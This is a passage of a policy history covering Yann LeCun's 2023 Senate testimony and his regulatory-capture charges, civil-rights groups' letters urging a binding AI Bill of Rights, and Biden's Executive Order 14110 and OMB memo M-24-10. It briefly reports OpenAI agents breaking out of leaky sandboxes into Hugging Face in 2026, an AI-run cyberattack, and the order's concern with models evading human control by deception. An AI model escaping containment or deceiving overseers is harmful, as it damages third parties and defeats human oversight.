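On 19 September 2023, LeCun testified to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on Meta's behalf. His five-page written statement, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023), never mentions extinction or loss of control. He wrote that the most powerful systems were "quite far from approximating human intelligence", and that a child easily learns to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, while no machine could do the same at home. He named familiar risks, such as phishing and misinformation.

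LeCun's statement was more open to government regulation than his public remarks would suggest. He wrote that democracies had an "urgent need" to agree on common standards, and that Meta would welcome work with regulators on transparency, safety measures and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. He called the voluntary commitments that seven companies had made to the White House in July "a critical step". Those commitments include testing whether a model can copy itself, a danger he had treated as science fiction when he spoke to Griffiths. In the rest of the statement, he argued that if companies shared their models, more people could find and fix the faults, and American technology would become the standard on which others built.

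His spoken answers in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2024) were a little blunter. He told Senator John Cornyn that researchers had repeatedly expected a new idea to produce human-level intelligence, and that "over and over again, the answer has been no". He said this was also why there were no self-driving cars, but Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked what he wanted the law to do about open models, LeCun said that the government should neither require them nor regulate them out of existence. He said that some people argued future AI would be too dangerous for everyone to have, but that he and Meta believed openness was the way to make it safe. He told Ossoff that AI assistants would come to hold all human knowledge, and that it would be "too dangerous" for this to be proprietary.

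The senators were worried about other things. Mark Warner, the chairman, said the most immediate harms were damage to trust in elections and in financial markets, and compared LeCun's talk of democratising access with the early promises of social media. Ron Wyden asked whether Meta would support his bill requiring companies to test their systems for bias in housing and health care. LeCun said he and Meta shared the bill's principles, but he did not know the details. Angus King asked all the witnesses to send him a list of problems for Congress to address, because the senators needed to know the purpose of a law before they could start writing it.

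At this hearing, LeCun came across as a moderate who wanted common standards and open research. The committee's members were asking about China, jobs and fake videos, so he had no need to attack the extinction framing. He was also speaking for a company that had signed the July commitments alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Six weeks later, he publicly accused the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind of trying to capture their regulators.

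### The charge of regulatory capture

LeCun had been making a similar accusation since the spring. In Paris he said that companies backing a licence for large models wanted to suppress competition from start-ups and open-source developers. On 19 October he told the *Financial Times* that such companies "want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", as PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* reports. Ten days later Tegmark praised Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen for seeing that nobody could refute the case for extinction risk with "snark and corporate lobbying alone". LeCun replied that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei were the ones "doing massive corporate lobbying". NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim* quotes him predicting that if they succeeded, "a small number of companies will control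 AI".

LeCun said that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who lobbied for profit and wanted to ban open research, though he did not accuse the three of lobbying for profit themselves. Marc Andreessen had drawn a similar distinction in June, when he said he thought the AI debate had both "Baptists" and "bootleggers". He borrowed the terms from the economist Bruce Yandle's account of American laws against Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers supported because they profited from them.

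LeCun expected people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants. He argued that if rules on research made it too risky to publish a model, a few companies in California and China would run all the assistants and control people's "entire digital diet", which would harm democracy and cultural diversity. He thought products needed rules in life-critical uses such as driving aids, but he objected particularly to limits on research based on the amount of computation used.

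Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, made the charge more strongly. DailyAI quotes him as telling *The Australian Financial Review* that large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source. In *Keep Open Source Free!*, Ng (2023) also accused some non-profits and individuals of exaggeration. He described a separate group in Washington that wanted to restrict open models for fear that hostile countries would use them. Like LeCun, he wanted governments to regulate applications, such as a medical device that talks to patients, but not the general model underneath.

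Ng wrote that few of the senior American officials he spoke to took extinction seriously. The topic "tends to lead to eye-rolls", he said, whereas disinformation worried them. He thought the EU took extinction more seriously. If he was right, the extinction warnings had less influence in Washington than their critics feared. But he was campaigning when he met these officials, and people often tell a campaigner what he hopes to hear.

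Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could "speak freely about the existential threat", which did not fit the claim that he was part of a corporate conspiracy. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture. He listed near-term harms such as bias and deepfakes, then misuse by bad actors, then the long-term problem of controlling very capable systems. He said governments should start on the last problem early, and not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". He gave a reason to regulate but did not show who would gain from the rules.

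### Who stood to gain

A licence for powerful models would have suited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in one way, since they could afford the lawyers and safety tests. Meta had the opposite interest. It was giving away its Llama models, and The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* suggests that the company hoped to make them a standard platform, as Google had done with Android, and earn money from services on top. Two senators had already questioned Meta about the leak of the first Llama model. Nick Clegg, the company's president of global affairs, called fears about AI a "moral panic", as Hogg (2023) reported in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*. Investors also alleged regulatory capture. Mollman (2023), in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*, describes one who credited Silicon Valley's success to its distance from Washington.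 Ng himself ran a fund that backed AI start-ups.

The Decoder doubts that Meta's commercial interest explains LeCun's position, because a scientist of his standing could have worked anywhere and may have started the company's open-source policy himself. That defence is fair, and it applies equally to Hinton, Bengio and Russell, none of whom was selling a model. Commercial interest largely explains which side the company heads took, but it explains little of the split among the scientists. One exception among the company heads was Aidan Gomez of Cohere, which also sold language models. He told journalists before the Bletchley summit that existential risk was a distraction for public policy.

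If the labs were using fear to get rules that would hurt competitors, we would expect them to have asked for such rules and then supported them when legislators wrote them. Altman did ask for licences in May 2023. But the proposal he and two colleagues published that month exempted open-source projects and companies whose models fell below a high capability threshold. OpenAI also lobbied for lighter duties under the EU's AI Act and argued that its general-purpose models were not inherently high-risk.

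Opponents of regulation also lobbied governments. Kahn reports that LeCun advised President Emmanuel Macron on AI policy in June 2023. In November, France and Germany objected to the AI Act's proposed duties for makers of general-purpose models. LeCun's advice may have contributed, but France also had a promising company to protect, Mistral, which had raised €105 million four weeks after it started.

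A California bill provided a clearer test in 2024 of the idea that AI companies had spread fear in order to get regulation. SB 1047, which the state legislature passed, would have required safety plans and a way to shut down models that cost more than $100 million to train. Small competitors' models cost far less than that. OpenAI opposed the bill, saying that the federal government should make such rules, and Google and Meta also objected. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after getting several of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Bengio, Hinton and Russell supported the bill, while LeCun and Ng attacked it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The scientists' positions matched their stated beliefs. OpenAI and Google reacted as ordinary companies do to a new cost, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had wanted such a law.

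The charge fits 2026 better. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis spent months briefing the Trump administration and other laboratory heads on a new standards body. His model is FINRA, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by their fees. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the staff for a complicated certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder. The companies that would dominate such a body are now lobbying for it. They may also sincerely think it necessary, since the proposal followed a scare over the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Mythos. LeCun's warning about concentration doesn't settle whether the danger from AI is real, but rules can entrench large firms whatever their motives,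 so any licence should address that risk, for instance by exempting small developers.

### LeCun's claims in late 2026

Later results have contradicted LeCun's account of what language models cannot do. Agents built on them now finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Both require the kind of long reasoning chains that his formula ruled out, and the models manage them partly by checking and correcting their own work. His five-year bet runs until June 2028, but the leading systems are still based on autoregressive models. He was more accurate about the physical world. Robots have loaded dishwashers in companies' demonstrations, but few households own a robot that can do this.

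LeCun's response to a security breach in 2026 weakens his case on extinction more than he allows. In 2023 he said that language models would be intrinsically unsafe if they reached human level, but he relied on them never reaching it. He also trusted that people were "not stupid enough" to release powerful systems without testing them thoroughly in sandboxes. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable" and that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He called the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed". But Russell's coffee robot also does exactly what its makers asked, and it is still dangerous. If the leading laboratories cannot build a secure sandbox, LeCun's turbojet comparison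 is less reassuring, because aircraft became safe under strict inspection and certification.

Some of LeCun's arguments still hold despite the progress of language models. Intelligence does not by itself produce a desire to dominate, and Bengio never claimed that it did. A few companies could control what people read, regardless of how capable their systems are. The case for regulating uses rather than research also does not depend on LeCun's forecasts, although it is weaker when a system can cause damage during testing, before it becomes a product.

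LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years there and founded AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion to develop world models, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). He still calls language models a dead end, Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. In a conversation published in *Daedalus*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss scientific uses for world models, such as using a predictive model to find the steps that would give a chemical compound a desired property. His views on extinction therefore did not depend on his salary from Meta, though he now has a company whose prospects improve if language models fail.

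LeCun has continued to accuse AI companies of seeking regulatory capture. In late 2025, after Anthropic reported a cyberattack carried out largely by AI, he accused the company of frightening people with questionable studies, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. But by October 2026, he was explaining Amodei's warnings differently. He told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded" and influenced by effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risks, and that talk of AI killing everyone was the worst marketing campaign imaginable. In 2023, LeCun had described Amodei as what Andreessen calls a bootlegger, someone who stands to profit from regulation. He was now describing him as a Baptist, Andreessen's term for a sincere believer in the danger.

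## Civil-rights groups' letters to President Biden before the Executive Order

While LeCun and Bengio argued about AI that had not yet been built, American civil-rights groups were writing to the White House about software that landlords, employers and police departments already used. They wanted President Biden to issue an executive order making the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights binding. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government. It can set conditions for companies that want federal contracts or grants, but imposing new duties on companies in general takes an act of Congress.

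### The Blueprint and its authors

Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, led the drafting of the Blueprint at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. She announced it in October 2022 with the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler and Ami Fields-Meyer, chief of staff of the office's science and society division. In *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) wrote that they had spent a year consulting hundreds of people, from high-school students to chief executives. The people they hoped to protect included older Americans who lost health benefits when an algorithm changed, and Black patients who missed a kidney transplant because software assumed they were at lower risk of disease.

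The Blueprint's five principles cover safety, discrimination, privacy, explanation and access to a human being. A technical companion gives practical steps for each. To prevent discrimination, for example, developers should use representative data, test for disparities before and after launch, and have an independent assessor report the results in plain language.

The Blueprint was "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy", according to its disclaimer, quoted in National Law Review, and it created no legally enforceable rights. A pensioner whose benefits an algorithm had cut could not use the Blueprint to demand an explanation, and the agency could keep using the algorithm. Existing law gave some protection. Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, told theGrio that many of the AI harms people feared were "already against the law", and that four federal agencies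 had promised to enforce those laws. But a job applicant can usually sue only after an employer has rejected her, and only if she discovers that software played a part. Maya Wiley, head of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a large coalition of advocacy groups, told theGrio that "we'd rather prevent people from being harmed than litigate after they are".

### The campaign for a binding order

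Nelson left the White House in February 2023 and became a fellow at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. In April the Center for American Progress (2023) called for an "immediate executive order" to implement the Blueprint. It also wanted a White House council on AI and a national plan for dealing with job losses, according to Axios' *Progressives press Biden to issue an AI executive order* (2023).

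On 13 June, over 60 groups made a more modest request in the Leadership Conference's *Next Steps to Advance Equity and Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence*, asking the White House to make the Blueprint binding through guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending and programmes. On 21 July, when it announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, the administration disclosed that it was preparing an executive order. Letters sent after that could have influenced the order's contents, but not Biden's decision to issue one. The April report could have contributed to that decision.

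On 3 August 2023 the Center for American Progress and eight other organisations, including the Leadership Conference, the NAACP and the Center for Democracy & Technology, wrote to Biden and Vice President Harris. They now thought OMB guidance "alone is not sufficient" and wanted the order itself to make the Blueprint binding, with the guidance explaining how agencies should comply. They also rejected the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the government's standards institute, as a substitute. They argued that a biased system is broken and that nobody can trust its decisions.

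The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote separately to Harris the same day. Its letter, *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023), focused more on intelligence agencies and the armed forces, which were starting to use AI in deciding whom to watch and even whom to target with lethal weapons. The ACLU complained that the public knew "almost nothing" about these systems. It also asked agencies to set standards for auditing AI in the industries they regulate, which would cover many companies that never sell to the government.

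Upturn, a research and advocacy group in Washington, sent a more technical letter on 7 August. On 5 September 2023 the Center for American Progress and its partners wrote again, this time with more than 60 signatories, including the Service Employees International Union, the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers. They cut their case to five demands and added that agencies should enforce antitrust law.

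Taken together, the groups asked the administration to:

1. make the Blueprint binding on all federal agencies, and on contractors and grantees (3 August and 5 September);
2. use no AI system unless somebody has shown that it is effective, safe and non-discriminatory (3 August, with similar wording on 5 September);
3. stop using systems that do not follow the Blueprint's principles (3 August);
4. exempt no part of the government, including law enforcement and national security agencies (3 August and 5 September);
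5. issue and enforce guidance on hiring software, management by algorithm and workplace surveillance (13 June);
6. require a plan from each agency within 90 days and full compliance within a year (3 August and 5 September);
7. write new regulations where the Blueprint's goals need them (3 August and 5 September);
8. limit the personal data that agencies collect, and support a federal privacy law (3 August and 5 September);
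9. publish clearer and fuller lists of the AI that agencies use, with annual reports on their progress (3 August);
10. have agencies and companies test for discrimination and look for less discriminatory models (7 August).

The second demand would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would need evidence that a program worked and treated people fairly before using it, rather than being free to use it until somebody showed that it did harm. The groups did not say how much evidence would be enough or how large a disparity would disqualify a system.

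The demands about federal money would have left many of the people in the groups' examples unprotected, even if Biden had accepted them all. A private landlord who bought tenant-screening software with his own money would have had no new duty. The rules would have helped Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after a false face-recognition match, only if the police had used a federal grant to pay for the software. The ACLU and Upturn therefore also wanted agencies to use their existing powers over private companies.

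### Upturn's case for collecting data on race

Many proposals for regulating AI require audits for discrimination. Upturn's *Advancing Anti-Discrimination Testing in an Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) addressed two practical problems with such requirements: companies often do not know the race or sex of the people their software evaluates, and the proposals often do not say what a company must do if it finds a disparity.

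Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and an employer's software picks 240 of them for interviews. The employer can't tell from the overall selection rate of 24 per cent whether the software discriminates. To check, the employer has to know how many people in each group applied and how many of them the software chose.

| | White applicants | Black applicants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
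| Model A selects | 180 (30%) | 60 (15%) | 240 (24%) |
| Model B selects | 156 (26%) | 84 (21%) | 240 (24%) |

Under model A, a Black applicant is half as likely as a white one to get an interview. American regulators usually treat a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. An employer who has deliberately never asked about race cannot calculate this ratio. Removing race from the software's inputs does not help, because postcodes or schools can stand in for it.

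Upturn therefore wanted agencies to encourage or require companies to "collect, infer, and protect" demographic information. A company can infer race from details such as surnames and neighbourhoods, with some error. If it misclassified a random tenth of each group, model A's selection rates would appear to be about 29 and 17 per cent. The gap would look smaller than it was but still be obvious.

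Upturn also wanted companies to search for alternatives like model B. Developers can often build several models that are equally accurate overall but make different mistakes about different people. If models A and B are equally accurate, the employer loses no accuracy by choosing B, whose ratio is just above four-fifths. Upturn cited research that found an equally accurate, less discriminatory model "almost always exists", but Upturn's more cautious claim, that companies will often be able to find one, is easier to defend. Upturn also proposed a technology office in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. The government has long sent undercover testers to catch discriminatory landlords and lenders, and the office would develop similar tests for algorithms.

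Upturn's proposal conflicts somewhat with the coalition's demand for privacy. The nine groups wanted limits on collecting sensitive data, and data about race is among the most sensitive. Data & Society, a research institute in New York, signed both letters. An exception for anti-discrimination testing, with strict limits on any other use of the data, would resolve most of the conflict, but the groups did not propose one in these letters.

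The legal basis for Upturn's tests has since weakened. The tests look for disparate impact, which occurs when a practice shuts out one group much more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws against disparate impact. In July 2026 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) asked a commission of House Democrats to support mandatory bias testing and to write liability for disparate impact into legislation.

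### The lawmakers' letter of October

On 11 October, Senator Edward Markey, Representative Pramila Jayapal and 14 other Democrats in Congress took up the coalition's main demand. Their letter asked Biden for "vital near-term safeguards" and described the arrest of a woman, eight months pregnant, for carjacking after a false face-recognition match (Office of Sen. Edward Markey, 2023). Hers was the sixth known wrongful arrest of a Black person in the United States because of such an error.

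The lawmakers were more specific than the coalition about purchasing. They wanted sellers to get an independent assessment of the effects of any service that relied on an algorithm before an agency bought it. But they asked for less on law enforcement and national security, where they wanted the principles to apply "wherever possible", while the coalition had rejected any exemption. They were also willing to let Biden put the Blueprint into "subsequent executive orders" if he left it out of this one. When he signed the order on 30 October, Markey and Jayapal applauded him for "heeding our call", although he had met only some of the coalition's demands (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal, Markey Statement on President Biden’s AI Executive Order*, 2023).

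### Business opposition

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, had criticized the Blueprint before the letters began. In February 2023 it filed freedom-of-information requests with six agencies about how officials had written the Blueprint, and complained in *U.S. Chamber Submits FOIA Requests to Force AI Bill of Rights Transparency* (2023) that they had not consulted enough. Two weeks after the coalition's first August letter, the Chamber requested records on whether officials were using the Blueprint in government purchasing. It warned in *U.S. Chamber Warns Mandating AI Bill of Rights Undermines Global Competitiveness* (2023) that treating a "white paper" as policy would put American companies at a disadvantage.

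Nelson and her colleagues describe a year of meetings that included business associations, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint about consultation, though officials can listen to companies and still ignore them. The Chamber had a better argument when Jordan Crenshaw, one of its senior vice presidents, told Axios that a binding Blueprint would "fly in stark contrast" to what the White House had said when it launched the document. In 2022, companies had less reason to contest the wording of a voluntary guide than they would have had to contest a binding rule. A president can also sign an executive order without the public comment period that new regulations normally require.

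The Chamber also told Axios that the requirements would be burdensome, and hard to enforce without guidance on implementing them. The coalition had partly anticipated this by asking OMB for detailed instructions. But officials would still have had to turn broad principles into tests that a purchasing department could apply, with only 90 days to plan how.

The warning about competitiveness was weaker, since a company could have kept selling the same product to private customers in the United States and abroad. However, the coalition hoped the rules would spread. The nine groups pointed out that the federal government was one of the largest buyers of technology and had "enormous ability" to shape the market. If they were right, suppliers would change their products for all customers, and the costs that worried the Chamber would spread too.

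### Access to the White House

The groups also made their case in person. Officials from Harris's office attended the session with union leaders on 30 June, according to the White House, and Harris led the meeting on 12 July. Five of the ten organisations at that meeting later signed at least one of the August and September letters. According to the White House, the cases they raised at the meeting included women who lost job interviews because of a biased algorithm, and warehouse workers who skipped breaks because automated trackers were monitoring them. Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO told theGrio she was worried that officials might, in the name of efficiency, cut government jobs that had helped many Black workers into the middle class.

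Some of the campaigners and officials had worked together before. Neera Tanden, Biden's domestic policy adviser, had run the Center for American Progress until 2021. She attended the July meeting, and the groups copied her on their letters. Axios' *Harris tech advisers to watch* (2024) describes Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, as a go-between for the government and civil society. On 3 October Prabhakar gave the keynote at an event on the Blueprint where Nelson, Friedler and Givens also spoke, according to a Data & Society programme (2023).

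Fields-Meyer, who had helped lead the work on the Blueprint, had by then become a policy adviser to Harris. According to his Tech Policy Press biography, *Ami Fields-Meyer*, he led the development of the order's measures to protect vulnerable people. His role makes it likely that the Blueprint influenced the order, but it is harder to tell what the letters added, because he did not need to be persuaded of principles he had helped write. Outside pressure may still have helped him win arguments with colleagues who had other priorities.

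### What the groups said about extinction

None of the groups' letters mentions extinction or loss of control. The coalition asked Biden to protect the public from "current and potential harms", and all its examples were of ordinary software making decisions about people. The groups probably saw little to gain from attacking the extinction framing. The administration had answered a question about human extinction in March by pointing to the Blueprint, and the groups wanted it to go further in that direction.

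Givens came closest to a direct challenge when she spoke to Harris in July. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology, she warned that attention to generative AI, or to "the long term risks of highly capable models", could distract from harm that AI was already doing. But she asked Harris only to keep working on that harm "even as you address other AI issues too".

Nelson was more critical of AI safety as a field. In July she and the philosopher Seth Lazar published an editorial in *Science*. Its opening appears in the Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?*. They noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from their current products. They considered the field's technical agenda inadequate and called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and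 institutions that use it. They accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous and argued that only this approach could limit the danger.

The groups' demands were also compatible with measures against catastrophe, because a president can use the same order to tell agencies what software to buy and to tell the makers of very powerful models to report their safety tests. Encode Justice, a youth organisation whose founder attended the July meeting, worked on both problems and later co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks. Some members of Congress also supported both aims. In a letter to Harris on 31 October about her trip to the Bletchley summit, Markey and Jacobs (2023) and their colleagues called reducing global security risks "an important priority" but asked her to promote a definition of AI safety that included existing harms to workers, consumers and marginalised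 communities.

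## What the US Executive Order of October 2023 took from each side

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, 19 days after Markey, Jayapal and their colleagues wrote to him. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) takes up 36 pages in the Federal Register. It required companies to report to the government on their most powerful models and began the process of setting binding rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. The words "extinction", "existential" and "catastrophic" do not appear in it. In his opening paragraph, Biden named fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs and weaker competition before national security. But the section on safety and security is the longest, at about eight pages, while those on workers, civil rights and consumers total about seven.

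### The duty to report on powerful models

The security provisions apply to a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), has learned from broad data, usually without human labelling, and works in many contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

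The clause on evading control comes closest to the extinction framing. It covers a model that deceives the people in charge of it, the danger that worried Bengio and Russell, though it could also cover a person who uses a model to hide something from an inspector. A model meets the order's definition even if it has safeguards meant to block its unsafe abilities, so a company could not exempt its model by training it to refuse dangerous requests.

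Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing such models or intended to. The companies had to describe their training plans, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they protected both from theft. They also had to report the results of red-teaming. Until the government's standards institute, NIST, wrote guidance on testing, this covered any tests they had run on biological weapons, software flaws, influence over real or virtual events, and "self-replication or propagation", so a company that had run none had no test results to report. The list probably came from the voluntary commitments of July, in which seven companies promised to test for much the same things. Those companies also promised to test for bias and discrimination, which the order's list leaves out.

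Congress had passed no law on powerful models, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence and demand information from companies. Some Republicans and business groups objected that he was stretching an emergency power to cover ordinary software firms. He did not use it to license models or to stop anyone training or releasing them, so the order fell well short of both the pause letter and the licences Altman had suggested to senators in May.

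### The computing threshold

The definition was hard to apply in advance because nobody knows what a model can do until it is trained. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other criteria, the duty therefore applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications).

OpenAI has never published how much computing GPT-4 took, but outsiders can estimate it. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. According to a leak that circulated in July 2023, GPT-4 used about 280 billion parameters at a time and trained on about 13 trillion tokens:

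6 × (2.8 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13) ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 operations

The research group Epoch AI arrived at nearly the same figure. The threshold was therefore more than four times GPT-4's total. The pause letter had asked laboratories to train nothing more powerful than GPT-4, but Biden's order set no such limit and required them to report only much larger training runs. As far as outsiders knew, no model then on the market was large enough to meet the threshold.

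For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, because a fairly small model of this kind might help somebody design a pathogen. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. A cluster at that threshold would need about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, among the best then on sale, and at full speed would reach 10^26 operations in just under 12 days.

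A number like this is easy to check, but it measures size rather than danger. Developers also keep learning to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models. Biden therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to update the criteria regularly. The department began demanding reports in January 2024. The first released model thought to have exceeded the threshold, xAI's Grok 3, came out in February 2025, when the order was no longer in force.

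### Workers, civil rights and consumers

The order mostly directs agencies to issue advice to private employers, landlords and lenders. The Secretary of Labor had 180 days to publish best practices on AI at work, after consulting unions and others. These had to cover job losses, pay, health and safety, and the data that employers collect about their staff, but employers were free to ignore them. Biden also wanted guidance making clear that employers who monitor staff with AI must still pay them for every hour worked, as the law already required. This guidance could help a warehouse worker recover her wages if a tracker wrongly logs her as idle, but it would not limit the tracking.

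Housing officials had to explain how existing law applies to software that screens tenants, and the Secretary of Labor had a year to write guidance on discrimination in hiring by federal contractors. The Department of Health and Human Services had to publish a plan for states and cities that run benefit programmes with algorithms. Its aims included telling recipients about the software, checking for unjust denials and letting people appeal to a human reviewer. These aims apply the Blueprint's principles to an example the Blueprint gives, older people who lost health benefits when an algorithm changed.

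On policing, Biden mainly asked for a report. The Attorney General had a year to examine AI in sentencing, parole, surveillance and crime prediction, and to recommend safeguards and limits. The order does not restrict police use of face recognition, so it would not have prevented Robert Williams's arrest.

The order thus imposed a new duty on developers of the largest models but only reminded landlords and employers of existing ones. Its firmest instructions to write regulations also concerned security. The Secretary of Commerce had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. This difference arose partly because the Defense Production Act gave Biden power over industry for national defence, while no comparable act let him impose new anti-discrimination duties on companies in general. He also could not simply command independent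 regulators, so he "encouraged" one of them, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to consider requiring lenders to check their models for bias.

### The rules for agencies' own AI

A president has far more power over the government's own software. Biden told OMB to set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety, drawing on the Blueprint and on NIST's voluntary risk framework. OMB's *AI in Government Memo draft for public review* (2023) came out on 1 November, two days after the order. In March 2024, OMB's director, Shalanda Young, issued the final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), known as M-24-10. It gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to follow the practices or stop using the AI.

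The strictest rules applied to "rights-impacting" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's civil rights, opportunities or access to essential services. Young listed uses that counted as rights-impacting unless an agency showed otherwise, including face recognition, crime prediction, tenant screening, hiring, and decisions on asylum or benefits.

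An agency that wanted to use software to decide who qualified for a disability benefit, for example, first had to write down the software's purpose and expected benefits. It had to examine the data behind the software, test it in conditions close to real use, and compare its accuracy across demographic groups. Someone who had not helped develop the software, possibly another official in the same agency, then had to review the results. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the software. Once it was running, staff had to keep monitoring it and tell people when it had counted against them. Where practicable, people could appeal to a human or opt out of the AI. Air travellers, for instance, could refuse a face scan without losing their place in the queue, according to DataGuidance.

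Each agency had a chief AI officer who could waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer had to report every waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency had to publish a summary. But the officer was also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, and so had a reason to grant waivers generously. Agencies could also ask OMB for an extension of up to a year.

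Federal police had to follow the rules, but they did not have to offer an opt-out from AI that they used only for criminal investigations, and they could delay telling a suspect about it. Intelligence agencies were exempt from the minimum practices, and the memo did not cover AI in national security systems, which Biden addressed in a separate memorandum in October 2024 with its own list of prohibited uses. The rules did not apply to state and local police, even when they bought software with federal grants, because Young only encouraged agencies to attach the practices to grants. Before using the software that misidentified Williams, a federal agency would have had to compare its accuracy across racial groups, but Detroit's police would not have had to.

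### The civil-rights groups' demands, one by one

The groups made ten main demands between June and September 2023. Together, the order and the memo met two of them, partly met seven and refused one, if the national-security exemptions are counted only against the fourth demand.

| Demand | Result | What the order and the memo provided |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Make the Blueprint binding on agencies, contractors and grantees | Partly met | Rules for agencies, including for AI they buy from contractors, but not for grantees |
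| 2. Use no AI without evidence that it is effective, safe and non-discriminatory | Partly met | Tests before use, but only for AI that affects rights or safety, and with waivers |
| 3. Stop using systems that do not follow the principles | Met | A deadline to comply or stop |
| 4. Exempt no part of the government | Partly met | Rules for federal police, but exemptions for intelligence agencies and national security systems |
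| 5. Issue and enforce guidance on hiring software, management by algorithm and workplace surveillance | Partly met | Voluntary best practices, and guidance on contractors' hiring |
| 6. Require plans within 90 days and compliance within a year | Partly met | Plans due about 11 months after the order, and compliance after 13 |
| 7. Write new regulations where the Blueprint's goals need them | Refused | Only encouragement for independent regulators to consider new rules |
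| 8. Limit the data agencies collect, and support a privacy law | Partly met | A review of the personal data agencies buy, and a call from Biden for Congress to pass a law |
| 9. Publish fuller lists of agencies' AI, with annual reports | Met | Yearly public lists, with the risks of each sensitive use and how the agency manages them |
| 10. Test for discrimination and look for less discriminatory models | Partly met | Tests by agencies, but no duty to search for alternatives and no new duty on companies |

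For the AI it covered, the memo largely reversed the burden of proof, as the second demand required. An agency needed favourable test results before it could start using a system. But neither Young nor the groups said how large a disparity would disqualify a system.

Young required agencies to look for disparities between racial groups, but did not tell them to collect or infer the racial data that Upturn had wanted for such tests. Agencies that found a disparity had to reduce it if it led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or made the outcome less equitable. They did not have to look for a fairer model that was equally accurate.

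Privacy is the one Blueprint principle that the memo mostly leaves out. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) reports that some officials thought the Privacy Act of 1974 already did everything necessary, which made new privacy rules hard to justify inside the government. Friedler co-wrote the Blueprint and contributed to the memo.

Friedler and Andrew Selbst, a law professor, also compare the memo with the Blueprint. The two documents define the rights they protect in nearly the same words, and some sentences about testing are almost identical. Friedler is describing the influence of her own work, but anyone can check the comparison. The overlap is strong evidence that much of the memo came from the Blueprint, particularly because Biden had also told OMB to use NIST's framework, which lets each organisation decide which risks matter.

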